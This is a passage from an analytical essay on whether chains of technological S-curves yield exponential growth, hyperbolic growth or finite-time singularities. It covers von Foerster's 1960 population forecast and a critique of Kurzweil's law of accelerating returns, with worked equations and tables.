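| 0 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 1.29 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 1.41 |
| 5 | 1.17 | 1.50 | 0.78 |
| 7 | 1.58 | 2.38 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 6.1 | 4.7 | 1.29 |
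| 15 | 11.7 | 15.0 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 61 | 47 | 1.29 |

The ripple moves the level between about a third below the trend and about 40% above it. On a logarithmic chart covering sixty years, in which the trend rises a millionfold, this would look like slight waviness, but over a few years it dominates. Between years 2 and 6, the level rises by only 30%, while the trend rises by a factor of 2.5. Someone with only those four years of data would probably conclude that growth was ending. A plateau is therefore weak evidence that a chain has stopped, unless it lasts much longer than the usual interval between steps.

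The size of the ripple depends mainly on how much of each interval a curve spends climbing. Here a curve takes 4.4 years to get from 10% to 90% of its gain, then flattens until the next one starts. In the earlier example of ten steps that each doubled the gain, each climb took about nine years out of ten, and the ripple was only about 3% either way. Steps can also be too short to notice. In Forethought's example of a microphone 30 metres from a loudspeaker, the howl of feedback grows in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to cross the gap, but people often don't hear the separate steps.

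There is one condition on all this. The sum is finite only if g is positive and less than r.

The upper limit comes from the early tails of the later curves. Long before its midpoint, a logistic curve grows almost exponentially at rate r, so at year 0 curve n contributes about q^n × exp(−rnT). Each later curve contributes q × exp(−rT) times as much as the one before. In the worked case this ratio is about 1/2,200, so the later curves add almost nothing. If r were only 0.2 per year, which is below g, the ratio would be about 1.35. At year 0, the next four curves would contribute 1.2, 1.8, 2.5 and 3.4, and the contributions would keep growing without limit.

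A new technology that grows more slowly than the trend must have been above the trend at some point in the past. Under the logistic formula, a computer from the distant future would already outperform today's. Real technologies contribute nothing before someone invents them, so the infinite sum shows that the formula no longer describes them sensibly. If every curve instead starts from zero at a definite date, with the same delay before its midpoint, the upper limit disappears and the ripple result still holds.

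The lower limit on g applies to a chain with an endless past. When g is positive, the completed curves get smaller going back in time, and their gains have a finite sum. If all gains were equal, g would be zero, and the endless past would already have raised the level to infinity. A chain with a first curve avoids this problem, so it can have equal gains and grow linearly, or shrinking gains and stay bounded. If its gains grow by a factor of q at each step, it settles into the exponential with a ripple after the first few steps.

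Real chains are also irregular. If the averages converge, the long-run growth rate is the average logarithm of the growth factors divided by the average interval. For example, if a doubling that takes 5 years alternates with a fivefold rise that takes 15, the level rises tenfold every 20 years, so the trend is still exponential, though the ripple is uneven.

### Equal steps on a logarithmic scale

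An S-curve on a logarithmic chart traces the logarithm of the level. Suppose one technology takes the level from 1 to 10, the next from 10 to 100, and a third from 100 to 1,000. The chart shows three identical S-curves, stacked one above the other, but the level itself rises by 9, then 90, then 900.

Equal steps in the logarithm are therefore enough for exponential growth. If each technology had instead added the same 9 units as the first, the level after ten steps would be 91 rather than 10 billion. So the statement that each new technology is as big an improvement as the last can mean that each multiplies the level by the same factor or that each adds the same amount. Holton meant a constant factor or something close to it, reasoning that original researchers take little interest in a 30% improvement and want a factor of three, five or ten.

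With constant intervals, the same list of gains gives these results:

| Gain from step n | Gains in the level | Gains in the natural logarithm of the level |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2^n | Bounded | Bounded |
| 1/n | Logarithmic | Linear |
| 1 | Linear | Exponential |
| 2^n | Exponential | Double exponential |

If the nth step adds 1/n to the logarithm, the logarithm rises by about ln n + 0.58 over n steps. This multiplies the level by about 1.8n, so the level grows linearly with the number of steps. In double exponential growth, shown in the bottom row, the logarithm grows exponentially. The level then grows faster than any exponential but remains finite at every date.

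The two columns differ only in the speed of growth. A ceiling exists in both or in neither, because a level has an upper limit exactly when its logarithm does.

The choice between fitting a logistic curve to the level or to its logarithm also matters for a single technology. If the logarithm follows a logistic curve while the level rises from 1 to 10, the level at the midpoint is the square root of 10, or about 3.2, which is only 24% of the way from 1 to 10. A logistic curve in the level would be halfway up, at 5.5. A forecaster who fits the wrong curve to early data will get the midpoint and ceiling wrong, even if growth is S-shaped.

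Some familiar measures, such as the Elo rating in chess, are already logarithms. Elo is the logarithm of a player's strength, where the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, which, as Forethought points out, means their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Each extra 120 points doubles those odds. A chain of equal Elo gains is therefore linear or exponential depending on whether one plots the rating or the odds.

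### Any rising curve can be built from S-curves

A sum of S-curves can approximate any smooth rising curve, including a straight line, an exponential or a curve that levels off. The method is to divide the time axis into short intervals and, for each one, add an S-curve whose gain equals the original curve's rise over that interval. If each S-curve rises mostly within its interval, the sum follows the original closely, and shorter intervals make the match closer. Finding S-curves inside a trend is therefore no evidence about where the trend is going.

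Kurzweil's and Modis's positions are both consistent with a chain of S-curves. If successive S-curves add gains of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and so on at regular intervals, the result is the exponential growth that Kurzweil expects. If they add 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, followed by 8, 4, 2, 1 and further halvings, the result is a larger S-curve like the one Modis describes, with a total gain that never exceeds 47. The first five gains are the same in both chains. The chains differ only in their later gains, which the shape of the individual curves does not determine.

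## When a chain of S-curves would reach infinity at a finite date

A finite chain always has a ceiling, so a chain can reach infinity at a finite date only if it completes infinitely many steps before then. Whether that many steps can fit depends on the intervals between them.

### The singularity theorem

The philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote Forethought's paper on the dynamics of intelligence explosions, turned this observation into an exact test for processes that grow in steps:

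A chain has a finite-time singularity exactly when its intervals have a finite sum and its gains have an infinite sum.

For the proof, suppose first that both conditions hold, and let t* be the sum of the intervals. Because the gains have an infinite sum, the chain passes any given level after a finite number of steps. Infinitely many intervals still remain after those steps, so the chain passes every finite level before t*.

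The level can reach infinity at a finite date only if both conditions hold. If the gains add up to a finite total, the level never exceeds the starting level plus that total. If the intervals add up to infinity, only finitely many steps finish by any given date, so the level is finite at every date.

Exceeding one condition can't make up for failing the other, and Forethought gives two examples. In the first, the nth interval is 1/n years and each step multiplies the level A by 2^A. Starting from 1, the level rises to 2, then 8, then 2,048, and then a number with 620 digits. These four steps take two years and a month. But the sum of the intervals, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., is infinite, so this chain never reaches a singularity.

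In the second chain, the nth interval is 1/n^1.01 years and the nth gain is only 1/n. The level has risen by about 2 after two years and a month, by 69 after 50 years, and by 516 after 100 years. About seven months later, it reaches infinity. A chain can therefore grow slowly for a century and still reach infinity at a finite date.

The theorem assumes that each gain arrives all at once. A gradual S-curve delivers half its gain by its midpoint, so the level still becomes infinite if infinitely many midpoints fall before t* and the gains of those curves have an infinite sum. But this requires either that the climbs also take less and less time or that infinitely many technologies are under development at the same time.

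A minimum time per step rules out a singularity, however large the gains. If no step can take less than a day, at most 36,525 steps fit into a century. Suppose each step takes a year and adds the square of the current level. Starting from 1, the level goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442, and after ten years it has 209 digits but is still finite. The continuous version of the same rule, dA/dt = A², reaches infinity after one year, when the stepwise version has only reached 2.

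The doubling time in this example shrinks towards zero, although the interval stays at one year. It averages 34 days in the fifth year and 17 days in the sixth. Growth with a shrinking doubling time is therefore faster than exponential, but it doesn't necessarily reach infinity at a finite date. A quantity that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after also has a shrinking doubling time. If its growth rate keeps rising by 10 percentage points a month, its level is roughly proportional to exp(0.05t²), with t in months, which is finite at every date.

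People or machines have to design, build and test each new technology, and that seems bound to take some time. If it always does, the theorem rules out a real singularity in any chain of technologies.

### Gains and intervals in a constant ratio

The simplest chain with a singularity has a first interval of T years, and each later interval is s times as long as the one before, with s below 1. The intervals add up to

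t* = T/(1 − s)

After n steps, the time left before t* is t* × s^n. If each gain is q times the one before, with q above 1, the level grows roughly in proportion to q^n. The first relation gives n = ln(t*/(t* − t))/ln(1/s), and putting this into the second gives

level ∝ (t* − t)^(−α), with α = ln q/ln(1/s)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". With q = 2 and s = 1/2, α is 1 and the level follows the simplest hyperbola, 1/(t* − t). The table shows other cases, all with a first interval of ten years.

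| q | s | Date t* | Behaviour near t* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | Year 20 | Grows like 1/(t* − t) |
| 4 | 0.5 | Year 20 | Grows like 1/(t* − t)² |
| 2 | 0.9 | Year 100 | Grows like 1/(t* − t)^6.6 |
| 2 | 0.99 | Year 1,000 | Grows like 1/(t* − t)^69 |
| 1 | 0.5 | Year 20 | Grows like the logarithm of 1/(t* − t) |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Year 20 | Levels off at twice the first gain |

The date depends only on the intervals. The gains decide whether the level becomes infinite on that date and how steeply it gets there.

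As s approaches 1, t* moves further into the future and the curve approaches an exponential with growth rate g = ln q/T. A chain with s = 0.99 would be very hard to tell from an exponential, because intervals that start at 10 years are still about 9 years long ten steps later.

When the S-curves are smooth, growth ripples around a hyperbola, just as it can ripple around an exponential. If each climb multiplies the level by q and takes s times as long as the last, the level is multiplied by q every time the time left before t* shrinks to a fraction s of what it was. The ripple repeats each time this happens, so it speeds up as t* approaches. Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, whose work Sandberg reviews, fitted curves with such accelerating ripples to world population, economic output and financial data.

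Forethought illustrates the case q = 2 and s = 1/2 with an idea from Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of artificial intelligence. Suppose AI systems do all the work of improving computers, and run on those computers themselves. Each time computing speed doubles, they work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first one takes two years, the total is

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years

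In this example the tenth doubling would take about a day and a half and the twentieth about two minutes, which is too short to build a new generation of chips. If no doubling can take less than three months, the first four still take 3.75 years, and after that speed doubles every three months. Growth is then exponential, so speed never becomes infinite at a finite date, but it still reaches 512 times its starting value in year 5 and about 537 million times in year 10.

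Solomonoff's own model was more complicated than the four-year sum. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, let c be the size of the computer science community, counting both people and AI systems, and x the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. The equations are

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

In the first equation, spending on AI at a rate R adds more researchers as computing gets cheaper. In the second, more researchers make computing get cheaper faster. Solomonoff chose the constant A so that human researchers alone would double x every four years. If R = 1, one year's spending at the starting price buys AI equal to the whole human community.

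Solomonoff calculated that c becomes infinite after 4.62 years if R = 1, after 11.11 years if R = 0.1, and after 21.51 years if R = 0.01. (Solving the equations again gives dates about a tenth of a year earlier.) A hundredfold cut in spending therefore delays the date by only 17 years.

He took the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down, not as a forecast, and predicted that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in about 11 years. He thought the critical assumption was that computing would keep getting cheaper, which had so far required a series of radically new technologies. He admitted that for technologies not yet discovered, he had only "a faith based on performance of the past". His argument for a singularity therefore depends on an endless supply of new technologies, which is the point in dispute.

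### Halving with each step or halving every decade

One claim about accelerating change is that each interval is half as long as the previous one. A similar-sounding claim, that intervals halve in length every ten years, has different consequences.

Suppose that intervals start at ten years in both cases. If they halve with each step, they last 10, 5, 2.5 and 1.25 years, and so on, and all of them are over by year 20. If they halve every decade, and the pace changes smoothly, the number of steps completed by year t is

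n = (2^(t/10) − 1)/ln 2

which is finite for every t.

| Year | Steps completed if intervals halve with each step | Steps completed if intervals halve every decade |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 15 | 2 | 2 |
| 19 | 4 | 3 |
| 20 | Infinitely many | 4 |
| 50 | – | 44 |
| 100 | – | 1,475 |

When intervals halve every decade, more and more steps fit into each decade, so each step shortens the interval by less than the one before. By the formula, the interval is about 14/n years after n steps. The sum of these intervals is infinite, like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., so the theorem rules out a singularity. If every step doubles the level, growth is double exponential.

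Kurzweil's claim that the pace of change doubles every decade is of this second type. The astronomer Gerald Hawkins made a claim of the first type. His formula, which Sandberg quotes, dates fundamental changes in human thought, with each interval a quarter as long as the one before. It gives changes in 1543, 1926 and 2021, with the next due around 2045 and infinitely many by 2053. Sandberg points out that the formula rests on five data points. That is too few to tell the two patterns apart, since they differ by only one step over the first 19 years of the table.

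### Equations without steps

Most models of accelerating growth have no steps. They use differential equations in which every improvement speeds up the next one immediately.

The roboticist Hans Moravec studied where such equations start to produce singularities. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, solved dX/dt = X^φ with X = 1 at the start. If φ = 1 + 1/m, the solution is

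X(t) = (m/(m − t))^m

which becomes infinite at t = m. That is 1 unit of time away if φ = 2, 10 units if φ = 1.1, and 100 units if φ = 1.01. For a quantity that starts out growing at 3% a year, one unit is about 33 years, so the dates are roughly 33, 330 and 3,300 years off. However close φ is to 1, the singularity recedes but never disappears as long as φ is above 1.

This is the geometric chain again, with doublings as the steps. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before when φ = 2, and 93% as long when φ = 1.1. The equation sets no minimum doubling time.

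Moravec also found equations that give faster than exponential growth without a singularity. For example, dX/dt = X(1 + ln X) gives X = exp(exp(t) − 1), a double exponential. Squaring the term in brackets gives X = exp(t/(1 − t)), which is infinite at t = 1. After n doublings, ln X is about 0.69n, so the next doubling takes roughly 1/n units of time in the first equation and 1.4/n² in the second. The doubling times have an infinite sum in the first equation but a finite sum in the second, so only the second reaches infinity at a finite date.

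Forethought gives a general test for growth that follows dX/dt = f(X), where f is always positive. A small rise dX takes a time dX/f(X), so the total time X takes to reach infinity is the integral of 1/f(X) from the starting level to infinity. X reaches infinity at a finite date exactly when this integral is finite. For a chain of S-curves, the corresponding condition is that the chain's intervals have a finite sum.

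Moravec's earlier work shows how hard it would be to see a singularity coming. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, assumed that each addition to the world's knowledge W multiplies computer speed V, so that V = exp(W). If people produce knowledge at a steady rate, speed grows exponentially. If computers also produce knowledge, in proportion to their speed, then dW/dt = 1 + V, and speed obeys

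dV/dt = V(1 + V)

The logistic equation, with its ceiling and growth rate set to 1, is dV/dt = V(1 − V). Changing the minus sign to a plus makes V grow to infinity at a finite date instead of leveling off. The table compares both equations with an ordinary exponential.

| Time | Logistic | Exponential | Moravec's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 | 0.0068 |
| −3 | 0.047 | 0.050 | 0.052 |
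| −1 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| −0.1 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 9.5 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | Infinite |

At time −5, all three are within 1.4% of one another. If speed initially doubles every two years, that is about 14 years before the singularity. Early data that fit an exponential well are therefore weak evidence against a singularity, for the same reason they are weak evidence against a ceiling.

Moravec came to think V = exp(W) was too optimistic, because new discoveries often make old ones obsolete instead of multiplying their effects. He tried weaker assumptions and found that V = W² still gives a singularity, while V = W gives only exponential growth. But all these equations leave out the delay before improvements take effect. Forethought notes that a singularity becomes impossible if today's growth depends on the level reached a fixed time ago, however short the delay.

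### Ceilings that rise

A logistic curve can reach infinity if its ceiling keeps moving up. Sandberg describes a model of this kind by Andrey Korotayev, in which population N and technology T (a level here, and no longer an interval) affect each other:

dN/dt = a(bT − N)N

dT/dt = cNT

The constants a, b and c are positive. At any moment, the population follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of bT, the number of people that existing technology can support. But a larger population improves technology faster, which raises the ceiling.

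The population grows at a percentage rate of a(bT − N) and the ceiling at a rate of cN. These are equal when the population is at a fraction a/(a + c) of the ceiling, and it always drifts towards that fraction. If a = c, for instance, it settles at half the ceiling and stays there while both rise. From then on

dN/dt = cN²

and the population follows a hyperbola. Someone who calculated the ceiling in any given year would get a correct, finite answer, and the population would pass it later anyway.

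The outcome depends on why the ceiling rises. In Korotayev's model, it rises because the population does. If it grew exponentially for an unrelated reason, the population would eventually grow exponentially too. In *Carrying capacity*, Meyer and Ausubel (1999) let the ceiling itself follow an S-curve as new technologies spread, which bounds growth. They report that this model fits the populations of England and Japan, with one change of ceiling in each.

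There is some evidence for feedback between population and technology over longer periods. The economist Michael Kremer built a model in which larger populations contain more inventors and inventions make it possible to feed more people. According to Sandberg, Kremer found that the population's growth rate had historically been proportional to its size, as hyperbolic growth requires. This supports the model for the past, but it doesn't show whether more people will always mean faster growth.

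### Innovations at ever shorter intervals

In *The dynamics of long-term growth*, Meyer and Vallee (1975) broke hyperbolic trends down into logistic curves. For such a trend to continue, new technologies would have to arrive ever faster. If the first interval lasts 64 years and each one after it is half as long as the last, the seventh lasts one year and the fourteenth less than three days. Meyer and Vallee were right to expect the pattern to break.

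The physicist Luís Bettencourt and colleagues reached a similar result for cities in 2007. Their starting point was a scaling law, which *A synergetic perspective on urban scaling, urban regulatory focus and their interrelations* gives as

Y = Y0 × N^β

where Y is some property of a city, N is its population and Y0 is a constant at any one time. Using data from the United States, Germany and China, they found three ranges for the exponent β. It is below 1 for infrastructure such as road surface, about 1 for individual needs such as housing, and above 1 for results of social contact such as income and patents.

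*Universities Scale Like Cities* puts the exponent for economic output and innovation at around 1.15. A city with twice the population then has about 2.2 times the output, or 11% more per person. Larger cities also have a faster pace of life, and *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening* mentions that people even walk faster in them.

Bettencourt and colleagues then assumed that a city spends its resources on maintaining what it has and on growing. With X for its size, R for the yearly cost of maintaining one unit and E for the cost of adding one, the growth equation is

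dX/dt = (Y0/E)X^β − (R/E)X

If β is below 1, maintenance costs eventually catch up with income and the city's size approaches a limit. If β is above 1 and income starts out higher than maintenance costs, growth accelerates and the city's size would reach infinity at a finite date.

Resources would run out first, and the model then predicts collapse. To avoid collapse, the city has to make an innovation that changes its resource limits and starts a new cycle of growth. Sandberg reports that the time available in each cycle is proportional to 1/X^(β−1), where X is the city's size when the cycle starts. With β = 1.15, a city that has grown tenfold has 71% as long to find the next innovation.

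This makes the city's growth a geometric chain. If the city grows tenfold in every cycle, then q = 10, s = 0.71, and infinitely many innovations would have to arrive within about 3.4 times the length of the first cycle, or about 340 years if the first cycle lasts a century. If there is a minimum time for making an innovation, the city must eventually fail to produce one in time.

The forecast is less certain than the exponents, which come from comparing cities of different sizes. A single city might not follow the same law as it grows. It could also stop growing and so avoid the deadlines, a possibility the equation leaves out.

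### The population curve that became infinite in November 2026

The best-known forecast from a hyperbola concerned the number of people in the world. In 1960, the cybernetics researcher Heinz von Foerster and two of his students, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, fitted a curve to 24 population estimates covering about two thousand years. It was close to

N = 1.8 × 10^11/(t* − t)

with t* at 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years. The date they printed was Friday, 13 November 2026. The choice of day was a joke, according to Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, since it was von Foerster's birthday.

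That day has now passed, with about 8.3 billion people alive. Here are the curve's values beside United Nations estimates, in billions:

| Year | 1960 curve | Estimated population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 |

For three decades, the main error was that the curve was below the actual population. In 1987, the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in *Science*. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found the population still ahead of the curve in 1994, while SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) reports that it began falling behind around 1993.

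Sandberg's departure date of 1970 seems to conflict with both, but growth slowed long before the population fell below the curve. On a hyperbola, the percentage growth rate has to keep rising. The actual rate peaked at about 2.3% in 1963, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*, and during the 1970s it fell below the rate that the curve required. By then the population was well above the curve, so the curve took another twenty years to catch up.

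Yakovenko refitted the data and found that growth was hyperbolic only from about 1700 to 2000. He plotted 1/N against time, which turns a hyperbola into a straight line that reaches zero at t*. The line for those three centuries reaches zero in 2030. A much slower curve fits the data before 1700, with its singularity in 3130. Yakovenko attributes the switch to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. If he is right, a change in technology brought t* forward by 1,100 years, so t* depends on current conditions and can move in either direction.

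The fitted date is also sensitive to the exponent. Using data up to 2000, Johansen and Sornette got an exponent of 0.88 for a singularity in 2030, 1.01 for 2040 and 1.14 for 2050. Yakovenko considers all three roughly consistent with a simple hyperbola. A good fit to a hyperbola can therefore leave the date of the singularity uncertain by decades.

After 2000 the data points depart from Yakovenko's line, and he predicts a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030 instead of a singularity. This prediction looks doubtful because the population was 8.06 billion in 2023 and has been growing by around 70 million a year, so it has probably passed 8.23 billion already. The United Nations expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

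Demographers objected from the beginning that the forecast was impossible. The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026) repeats one of their arguments, that the population can't double in less than the nine months a baby takes to develop. This limit rules out the singularity, but on von Foerster's curve the doubling time doesn't fall to nine months until the middle of 2025, when the population would be about 120 billion. The argument therefore gives only the latest date by which growth had to leave the curve. The real population left it decades earlier because people chose to have fewer children.

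### What a singular model can still predict

Sandberg quotes two economics papers that reject any growth equation in which knowledge becomes infinite in finite time. One also rejects equations in which knowledge was zero at some finite date in the past, and concludes that dX/dt = gX^φ is acceptable only when growth is exponential (φ = 1). Sandberg objects that a simplified model doesn't have to hold for all time. Physicists use theories of gravity that contain infinities, and treat the infinities as marking the limits of the theory.

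This seems right, and the same applies to exponential models. No population can grow exponentially forever, but Verhulst's figures for the early United States fitted an exponential for fifty years. Von Foerster's curve was also a reasonable guide for a while. Its forecast for 1990, made thirty years ahead, was only about 6% too low, but its forecast for 2020 was more than three times the actual population.

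A hyperbola can also correctly predict a very large rise before it fails. If a level follows 1/(t* − t) and the singular date t* is 100 years away, the level rises tenfold in the first 90 years and another tenfold in the next nine. A model that broke down one year before t* would have correctly predicted a hundredfold rise, but one that broke down thirty years before t*, as von Foerster's did, would have correctly predicted a rise of only about 3.3 times.

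## How transhumanist and singularity writers answer the ceiling objection

Few writers who predict a technological singularity rely on a curve like von Foerster's. Many of these writers are transhumanists, who want to use technology to extend human abilities and lifespans. They know that S-curves level off, and some expect the whole chain to level off too, but they don't think the ceiling is low or near enough to prevent radical change.

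### Kurzweil's premises

Kurzweil has made the most detailed case for continued exponential growth, which he calls the law of accelerating returns. It comes down to five premises:

1. Every technology eventually runs out of room for improvement.
2. A new technology then replaces it.
3. The replacement multiplies performance by about as much as the old technology did.
4. Better tools make each replacement arrive sooner.
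5. The final limits on the whole chain are very far away.

Hardly anyone disputes that single technologies reach limits. In 2001 Kurzweil expected Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to end by 2019 at the latest, when transistors would be a few atoms wide. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, raised a different objection in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000), asking whether histories like Kurzweil's just connect arbitrarily chosen milestones. Kurzweil answered that his trends became clearer as he added more machines, and that the extra points revealed a cascade of S-curves. This is a good answer for computing speed per dollar, because critics can add any machine he left out. It works less well for lists of great inventions, because somebody has to decide which inventions count as great.

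Kurzweil gives an economic explanation for why replacements arrive. He argues in *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)* that as a technology matures, pressure builds for a successor and research money flows towards it. The successor is often already in use in some niche. Around 1960, when engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes without losing the vacuum, transistors already had a strong market in portable radios.

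But pressure for a replacement doesn't mean one is possible. Physicists still wanted higher energies after 1960, but accelerators fell far below Holton's line. Kurzweil can point to computing, which had already switched technologies four times, and in 2001 he listed several candidates for the next switch, including three-dimensional chips, carbon nanotubes and DNA computing.

Four successes out of four is encouraging, but it is a small sample. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of further successes for someone who knows only the past count. After four in a row, it gives a 5/6 chance that the next change succeeds, a 1/3 chance that the next ten all do, and zero chance of an endless run. A list of candidate technologies justifies more optimism about the next change or two, but nobody can list candidates for the fiftieth.

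Exponential growth also requires replacements to multiply performance instead of adding a fixed amount to it. Kurzweil argues that inventors aim for multiples and that independent inventions multiply one another's effects. Moravec gave him examples in a 1999 email, which appears in *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (2002). A better algorithm might halve the computation needed to solve a problem. A better processor design might get twice the computation from the same number of gates, and better circuits might fit twice as many gates into the same space. Together, the three would raise performance eightfold.

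This helps Kurzweil answer an objection based on Rescher's law, which Sandberg reviews. According to this law, the number of first-rate scientific findings rises only with the logarithm of the total investment in research. If investment grows exponentially, findings arrive at a steady rate, which is enough for exponential progress if each finding doubles performance.

However, the progress then depends on exponential growth in spending. With a constant yearly budget, findings would arrive more and more slowly, and performance would grow only as a power of time. Kurzweil expects spending to keep rising because a technology that becomes more cost-effective attracts more money, but spending can't grow faster than the economy forever.

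Kurzweil bases his claim that replacements come ever sooner on improvements in tools. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, whereas later engineers had workstations that filled in many of the details. Kurzweil also claims that the pace of change doubles every decade, and concludes that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. A steady doubling every decade gives about 14,800 years, but he also expects the doubling to speed up.

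The historian Michael Bess, in *Appendix L*, objects that this soon becomes absurd. Kurzweil had predicted in *The Singularity Is Near* that twenty years' worth of progress would take fourteen years, and the next twenty years' worth only seven. Bess keeps halving the time for each 20-year block of progress and finds that the fifteenth would take about eight hours. But Kurzweil claims that the times halve every decade, not with every block. On that rule the first two blocks take about 13 and 7 years, close to his own figures, and the fifteenth takes about eleven months. That forecast is still extraordinary, but it isn't absurd in the way Bess describes.

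Max More, a philosopher and early leader of the transhumanist movement, raised a more serious problem in his dialogue with Kurzweil. Some parts of technological change speed up much less than computing does, and the slower parts hold back the faster ones. Electricity and the telephone took decades to have widespread effects, and companies that buy powerful software often fail to reorganise their work around it.

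Suppose, for example, that designing the first technology takes four years and the design time halves with each new one, but building the factories always takes one year. The intervals between technologies would be 5, 3, 2, 1.5 and 1.25 years, and they would never fall below one year however good the design tools became. Growth would speed up for a while and then settle into an ordinary exponential.

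Kurzweil replied that the slower parts are speeding up too, though at a lower rate. In 1985, speech recognition software with a 1,000-word vocabulary cost $5,000. By 2002, software with a 100,000-word vocabulary cost $50. If every part of the process keeps getting faster, the floor in the example disappears. The dispute depends on whether some part, such as construction or a medical trial, has a minimum duration, and falling software prices don't show whether one does. Even so, the two men's forecasts were close, with More's best guess for the singularity around the middle of the century and Kurzweil's about 2045.

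### How Kurzweil answers the rabbits in Australia

The classic objection to exponential forecasts is that a species in a new habitat, such as rabbits in Australia, multiplies exponentially only until it runs short of food and space. Kurzweil answered in 2001 that an evolutionary process has two "relatively unbounded" resources: the order it has already created, which includes better tools, and the variety of its surroundings, which keeps supplying new options.

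The appeal to better tools isn't very convincing, because the tools will keep improving only if progress continues, and that is what's in doubt.

*The Singularity Is Near* answers the objection under the heading "The Criticism from Malthus". Kurzweil accepts that information technology has a ceiling, but argues that computing or sending one bit takes so little matter and energy that the ceiling is far above the changes he predicts. In 2001 he had expected the limits to become an issue within a couple of centuries. His chain of S-curves is therefore bounded, and he and Modis disagree about how high the ceiling is.

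In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes that Kurzweil knows every exponential is really an S-curve or something similar but expects current trends to continue until they hit the limits of physics. Aaronson is less optimistic, mainly because he thinks human malice, stupidity and greed could end progress much sooner, which none of Kurzweil's premises rules out.

In 2001 Kurzweil applied the law of accelerating returns to all technology, but *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) limits it to technologies that give people greater mastery of information. These create feedback loops because they make further innovation easier. The restriction is sensible, since a better computer helps engineers design the next one, which isn't true of a product like a dishwasher.

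### Knowledge and computing power that drive each other

Kurzweil's 2001 essay also contains a mathematical model. Let V be the computing power that a dollar buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that more computing power produces new knowledge faster:

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Here c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. Putting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, so knowledge grows in proportion to itself. The solution is

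W = W₀ exp(c₁c₂t)

where W₀ is the knowledge at the start. Computing power grows exponentially at the same rate. W₀ has to be above zero, although Kurzweil's version leaves it out. He defines knowledge as all the computing done since time zero, times a constant, which would make it zero at the start and therefore zero forever.

An ordinary exponential did not fit his data, in which the doubling time kept shrinking. So he added N, the total spending on computation, and assumed that it grows exponentially at its own rate b:

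N = N₀ exp(bt)

dW/dt = c₂NV

Let a stand for c₁c₂N₀, the growth rate of knowledge at the start. Then

dW/dt = a exp(bt) W

The growth rate is now a exp(bt), which itself grows exponentially. Dividing by W and integrating from 0 to t gives ln(W/W₀) = (a/b)(exp(bt) − 1), and so

W = W₀ exp[(a/b)(exp(bt) − 1)]

The correct solution to the equations is a double exponential, whose growth rate rises by the same percentage every year. Kurzweil printed a different solution, which simplifies to a multiple of exp(Ct²), where C is a constant, and Sandberg repeats that form. Its growth rate rises by the same amount every year, so it is not a double exponential and does not solve the equations.

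The curve he fitted to twentieth-century machines, on the other hand, is a true double exponential. The number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys is

10^(6 × 3.4^x − 11)

where x is the number of centuries since 1900. The table gives its values, along with the doubling times they imply.

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
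| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10^9 | 1.2 years |
| 2050 | 4 × 10^26 | 8 months |
| 2100 | 2 × 10^58 | 4 months |

Kurzweil has always forecast that growth by 2100 will be astonishingly fast but still finite. In the 2002 dialogue, Max More distinguished a "wall" singularity, beyond which nobody can say anything useful about the future, from a "surge" of rapid but continuous change. Kurzweil took the wall to imply infinite change and described his own forecast as a surge, in which growth looks infinite only to people who can't follow it.

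The last row of the table conflicts with his statement that the limits of matter and energy won't be close this century. His highest figure for an ideal computer is about 10^50 calculations per second per kilogram, so $1,000 would have to buy about 230,000 tonnes of such a computer in 2100 to match the table. Either the curve fails before then or we reach the limits sooner than he said.

More recent growth has also been slower than the curve. In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil calculates that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as it did when *The Singularity Is Near* came out. That is a doubling every 16 months over about 18 years. The fitted curve gives a 220,000-fold rise between 2005 and 2023.

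The model also appears to greatly exaggerate how much extra spending speeds up progress. It makes the growth rate proportional to N, the amount spent on computation. The fitted growth rate rose by a factor of 3.4 during the twentieth century, so spending should have risen by the same factor. But actual spending must have grown at least several hundredfold, since the industry in 1900 consisted of little more than mechanical calculators and punched-card machines, and Kurzweil put spending at about a trillion dollars a year in 2002.

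### Why spending might not grow at its own rate

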